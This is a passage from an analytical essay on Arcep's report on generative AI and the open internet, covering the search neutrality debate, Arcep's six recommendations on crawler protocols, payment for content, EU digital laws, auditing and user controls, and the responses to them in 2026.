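Lawyers had a similar argument about search engines. Some critics of Google wanted "search neutrality", a legal duty to treat websites even-handedly in search results. Grimmelmann's *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) examined eight meanings of the term and concluded that none would lead to sensible regulation. He argued that search involves guessing what different people want, so regulators have no objective standard for judging the results. Eric Goldman's *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* quotes his reply to the demand for equal treatment, which was that people use Google because it differentiates among sites.

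James Grimmelmann, then a professor at New York Law School, also thought that neutrality rules could hurt users. In a 2011 blog post, also titled *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, he warned that spammers would love a uniform, fully transparent algorithm, and that poor websites would complain whenever better ones outranked them. This complicates Arcep's concern for creators, because some sites that lose visits may deserve to. Transparency may also need limits, since publishing the selection rules would help people manipulate the answers.

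Arcep does not discuss Grimmelmann's essay, but its position avoids much of his criticism because it does not ask AI services to treat all sources alike. Arcep wants to stop a powerful intermediary from using its position to exclude or disadvantage competitors, and to let users see and influence how the service chooses sources. Grimmelmann accepted that search engines raised legitimate concerns about competition, copyright and "stealth marketing".

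Arcep's wish for diverse sources is harder to defend against him. A regulator that required diversity would have to decide which views or sites were missing from an answer, and so what a good answer looks like. Letting users set their own preferences avoids this if the service follows them, but the services PEReN tested responded weakly to such instructions.

Grimmelmann's later article *Speech Engines* describes search engines as advisers that help users reach their own goals. That description fits LittleAI well and helps separate the reasons it might leave out Naël's service. If LittleAI predicted that Louise would not like the trails, it was doing its job. If it left him out because he had not paid, it misled her. If it did so because its owner runs a competing service, it may have broken competition law. Louise and Naël would see the same result in all three cases. To tell the cases apart,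 an auditor would need access to LittleAI's selection criteria and its owner's contracts.

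## Arcep's six recommendations and the response to them in 2026

Arcep presented *Generative AI* at the European Parliament in Brussels on 14 January 2026. The speakers were Laure de La Raudière, the MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. Arcep also held a panel with the European consumer organisation BEUC, two associations of telecoms and internet companies, and the economist Cecilia Rikap of University College London, but with nobody from an AI company.

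The report ends with six recommendations. Arcep cannot impose them, because its net neutrality powers cover only internet service providers. It offers them for public debate and leaves most of the work to EU lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies.

### Making openness a goal of AI policy

Arcep first wants more research on how AI affects the open internet. In the long term, it suggests making openness an explicit objective of the laws on digital services and AI. It points to a 2023 declaration in which the EU institutions promised to protect a neutral and open internet and stressed people's freedom of choice when interacting with AI. The declaration does not bind companies. An objective written into law would have more legal effect, since courts interpret legal duties in light of a law's aims, but it would still not specify what chatbot owners must do.

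For the research, Arcep looks to BEREC, of which it is a member. BEREC (2024) described AI built into services and devices as "a new gateway to the internet". BEREC (2025) included a report on AI, competition and internet openness in its 2026 work programme. The report will cover how algorithms that favour some content could distort competition, and what happens to openness when AI determines which information users see. BEREC defines openness as users' ability to access and distribute content without unlawful interference or discrimination, and to innovate. This definition does not mention the internet connection, so it matches Arcep's broad reading of the Open Internet Regulation.

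BEREC has not yet published its final conclusions. It planned to adopt a draft report for public consultation at its third plenary of 2026 and the final report at its first plenary of 2027. At its June meeting, BEREC (2026) approved an updated project plan for internal use only and set the next plenary for 1 October.

The Open Internet Regulation may soon be absorbed into a new law, the Digital Networks Act. The European Commission adopted its proposal for the act on 21 January 2026, a week after Arcep's event, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications published early assessment*. In its June position on the proposal, BEREC (2026) asked lawmakers to carry over the regulation's recitals, the opening passages that explain a law's aims and help courts interpret it. The proposal would also let the Commission adopt detailed implementing rules.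 If lawmakers keep that power, BEREC wants the Commission to be required to obtain BEREC's opinion first and take the "utmost account" of it.

The European Parliament was still working on the act in autumn 2026. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, Stecher (2026) criticised the report proposed by Parliament's lead negotiator, Michał Kobosko, for extending old telecoms obligations to new companies without real justification. That dispute is mostly about who should come under telecoms rules. Arcep has a more basic immediate interest in keeping the open internet principle strong for networks, because it can hardly extend a weakened principle to AI.

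### Common rules for crawlers and agents

The second recommendation concerns the technical links between AI services and websites. Arcep compares them to the connections between networks. When everyone uses the same open protocol, a newcomer does not need a separate technical arrangement with each partner.

Websites already have one such protocol for crawlers. A site's owner can place a text file called robots.txt at a standard address on the site, listing the parts that crawlers should stay out of. The rules can apply to all crawlers or only to those named in the file. A crawler that follows the protocol reads the file first and skips those parts, but the server will still send pages to a crawler that ignores it.

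The crawlers of major search engines normally followed these instructions, and websites had a reason to let them in because search engines sent visitors back. Arcep reports that some crawlers have stopped complying in recent years, and that a few send so many requests that sites become unavailable.

Arcep also makes the overly broad claim that no mechanism can filter out AI crawlers without harming a site's position in search engines. A site can use robots.txt to turn away a crawler that only collects training data and still admit one that only indexes pages for search. The problem arises when a company uses the same crawler for both, because the site must then accept both uses or neither. Arcep therefore asks companies to run separate, identifiable crawlers for training, ordinary search and agents. It also wants a more detailed standard that lets publishers permit one use and refuse another.

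Several groups were working on this when Arcep published. Researchers had proposed a format called ai.txt, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was updating its protocols for text and data mining, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core standards, was trying to define the different uses. Arcep worries that competing formats could fragment the web, and wants AI companies, publishers, regulators and civil society to agree on them. A better vocabulary would make publishers' wishes clearer, but crawlers could ignore the new file too, so enforcement would still depend on law or on companies that can identify and block crawlers.

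AI agents need a different kind of protocol, because they have to operate services as well as read pages. Arcep's main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A service provider runs a small program, an MCP server, that describes in a standard format what the service can do and what information it needs. The agent reads the description and sends a request in that format. The server then carries out the request and returns the result. Two other protocols, Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, let agents from different companies work together. They merged in August 2025.

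With MCP, an open protocol, Naël, the developer in Arcep's comic, could describe his hiking service once and make it usable by every compatible assistant. He would not have to build a separate connection for each, which would lower his costs considerably. But the company that controls an assistant could still refuse to connect it to his server, and a connected assistant could still choose a hotel chain's trails over his.

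### Paying for content

Arcep's third recommendation is about fair terms for the content that AI services use. One method is "pay-per-crawl", which Cloudflare was testing when the report appeared. Cloudflare protects around 20% of the world's websites from attacks and excessive traffic, so it can stop a crawler before it reaches the page. The system works as follows:

1. An AI crawler requests a page from a site that Cloudflare protects.
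2. Instead of code 200 and the page, the crawler receives code 402, "Payment Required", with a price set by the site's owner.
3. The crawler's operator can pay through an automatic transaction or go without the page.
4. If it pays, Cloudflare delivers the page and passes the money to the site.

Code 402 has been part of the web's basic protocol since the beginning, but websites have rarely used it. The network company Akamai offers a similar system with two partners, and Microsoft appeared to be planning a marketplace for publishers' content.

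Pay-per-crawl would let a small site charge for access without negotiating the kind of licensing deal that large newspapers sign. But a price per visit is a crude measure of value, because an AI company could pay to fetch an article once and then use it in thousands of answers. Arcep wants systems that distinguish, as far as technically possible, between training, citing a page in an answer and using it for an agent's task. A site could then charge more for training than for a citation that might bring it readers.

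Charging for content could also protect the companies already ahead. Arcep notes that the first AI developers collected web data without restriction, while newcomers may now be denied access or have to pay. It therefore wants content to be available to all developers, including small ones, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It suggests more public datasets, and trusted intermediaries to handle rights and payments for developers with few resources. These measures would reduce the newcomers' disadvantage but not remove it, because they would still pay more for content than the first developers did.

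For news, Arcep proposes borrowing from French press law. The *loi Bichet* of 1947 gives newspapers and magazines non-discriminatory access to distribution networks, so that a distributor cannot shut out a title. A reform in 2019 made Arcep the regulator of this system and extended the law to digital distribution. Two of its rules could serve as models for AI:

- Digital newsstands, which sell access to many titles, must accept publishers of political and general news that ask to join, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
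- News aggregators, which use algorithms to sort articles, must be transparent about how those algorithms work.

The transparency rule fits AI services fairly well, because they also select and rank articles. The newsstand rule is harder to transfer. A newsstand can add a magazine without removing another, but a chatbot answer has room for only a few sources. A duty to accept every newspaper's articles would make them available for retrieval and stop an AI company from signing with one publisher and refusing to talk to the rest, but it could not guarantee that any newspaper appeared in an answer. The rule also covers only political and general news, so it would not help Naël.

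### Applying the EU's existing laws

Arcep's fourth recommendation is to use existing EU laws, starting with the DMA. Arcep sent its proposals to the Commission in September 2025, during the law's first review. In its January report, it asked for changes to two obligations. The first change would let users choose another company's AI service when a gatekeeper builds its own into a product. The second would let other companies' agents use a gatekeeper's tools, such as its search engine, to respond to a user's request.

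The DMA has no category for generative AI. It can already cover AI features inside a gatekeeper's designated search engine, browser or operating system, but a separate chatbot would have to fit an existing category. Arcep thinks some chatbots could eventually qualify as browsers, search engines or intermediaries between buyers and sellers. It cites OpenAI's Atlas browser and shopping partnership with Walmart.

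In the consultation on the DMA review, some respondents wanted the law to cover AI and cloud services, while gatekeepers raised concerns about proportionality and the effect on users' experience, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes summary and responses to the consultation on the ongoing review*. BEREC (2025) also covered AI and cloud computing in its response. Arcep is also indirectly represented through BEREC's experts, who sit in the AI subgroup of the body that advises the Commission on the DMA.

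The trade association CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, took the opposite position in June 2026. Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, announced a study recommending that the EU deal with competition problems in generative AI through existing competition law, which Arcep has considered too slow since 2019. Which approach is better depends on how quickly AI markets will settle, and Arcep's evidence doesn't resolve that question. Waiting is risky if a few assistants are about to become unavoidable, but rules written for today's products could soon fit badly if new companies keep entering and business models keep changing.

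The DMA also covers cloud services, but no provider was a gatekeeper for them when Arcep published its recommendations. In November 2025 the Commission opened three market investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services, and whether the DMA's obligations suit the sector. Designation would stop the two companies from using data about AI developers on their platforms to compete with those developers. Arcep also sees a role for the Data Act, which makes it easier for customers to switch between cloud providers. The Act could apply to AI services sold through the cloud and help users take their data to a competitor.

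In a statement on its July report, Arcep (2026) listed its proposals for the DMA, including designating large cloud providers and paying more attention to AI built into existing services. It added that "recent European Commission work aligns with several of these recommendations", but did not say which recommendations or claim to have influenced the Commission's work.

The most concrete change came under the DSA in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which can include a written answer. The "very large" category starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Arcep had suggested in January that some generative AI services might qualify, given how fast they were growing, but there is no evidence here that its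 suggestion influenced the decision.

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT's search function and take steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to freedom of expression and media pluralism, so the assessment could cover a consistently narrow choice of news sources. The DSA also requires yearly independent audits and access to data for approved researchers. These duties take effect in December 2026, four months after designation, so their results are not yet known. The law does not give any website a right to appear in ChatGPT's answers. The designation also does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, which would take a separate decision under the DMA.

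### Measuring what AI services do

The fifth recommendation is to make AI services easier to audit and compare. Developers already test models for reliability and bias, but Arcep found few indicators of how models affect the internet, such as how diverse their sources are or whether they comply with open standards. It wants researchers and standards bodies to develop such indicators and AI companies to give independent researchers access to models and data. It also favours smaller, specialised models, which can be easier to audit, and techniques for marking AI-generated content.

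Arcep offers its tests with PEReN as a starting point, along with Compar:IA, a French government tool that lets people compare models. Independent organisations could publish results in a form that ordinary users understand, perhaps as labels. Public bodies could also require transparency and openness when they buy AI services, which would give companies a commercial reason to improve.

A label would take a lot of work, since it would have to name the product, unlike Arcep's anonymous results, and be updated as the product changes. Diversity is particularly hard to score because the right number of sources depends on the question. A service that cites four websites on how antibiotics work is not necessarily better than one that cites a single good medical source. The share of links that open, or of cited pages that support the answer, would be a simpler first indicator.

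### Letting users switch AI off

The last recommendation would give users more control. Arcep wants AI services to explain how they select sources and to disclose when someone has paid for a result through an advertisement or a sales commission. Louise, in Arcep's comic, would then learn about the deal between her assistant's owner and the travel agency.

Users should also be able to switch off AI features in other products, or choose which company supplies them. For example, someone could keep their word processor but replace its built-in writing assistant. When a service retrieves sources, users should be able to say which types they prefer. This would require changing the product itself, since such requests in the prompt mostly had no effect on the services PEReN tested.

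Arcep goes further on defaults and wants personalisation, stored chat histories and unrequested AI tools to be off until the user turns them on. This would prevent mistakes like Louise's driving holiday, but she would have to change the setting or keep telling the assistant that she loves trekking.

French survey figures in the 2026 edition of *L’état de l’internet en France* give some idea of how people might use these choices. Arcep reports that 51% of generative AI users use more than one service, so many already compare or switch. But the most common reason for using AI, given by 41%, was to save time and be more productive. People who want a quick answer may never open a settings menu, so the default matters more than the option to change it. Arcep also wants public training, so that people who do not understand AI tools do not become dependent on them.

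### How others responded

Arcep made generative AI the main theme of that annual report, published on 16 July 2026. In her editorial, de La Raudière repeated the case for open protocols, transparency and fair access to content, and warned that AI could partition the internet or even privatise it. The report also contained stronger evidence of AI use, which supports the claim that AI is becoming a gateway. Half of people in France used AI tools in 2025, 15 percentage points more than a year earlier, and 73% of users used them to look for information. Some 64% said they often or always checked what AI told them. If true, this would ease Arcep's concern that people accept a single answer, but survey respondents tend to overstate good habits.

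Arcep invited outside contributors to the annual report. Wikimedia wrote about how generative AI affects the richness of the internet, and the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, discussed EU rules that could limit concentration among AI agents. Arcep had published a separate report on AI's environmental footprint in May.

There have been few public reactions to the January report itself. BEUC is the clearest supporter of the wider effort. In *BEREC 2026 work programme* (2025), it "particularly supports" BEREC's planned study of AI and internet openness. BEUC wrote this two months before Arcep's report appeared, so it was endorsing further research, not the six recommendations. CCIA's opposition is also to something broader, the extension of the DMA to generative AI in general.

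French publishers have a stake in the proposals on payment and press distribution. Arcep interviewed two of their associations, the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG) and Spiil, which represents independent online publishers. It also interviewed the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Arcep states that the conclusions are its own and not those of the people it consulted, so the interviews do not show that these groups support the proposals. Arcep also interviewed four people from Cloudflare, which could profit directly if pay-per-crawl spread.
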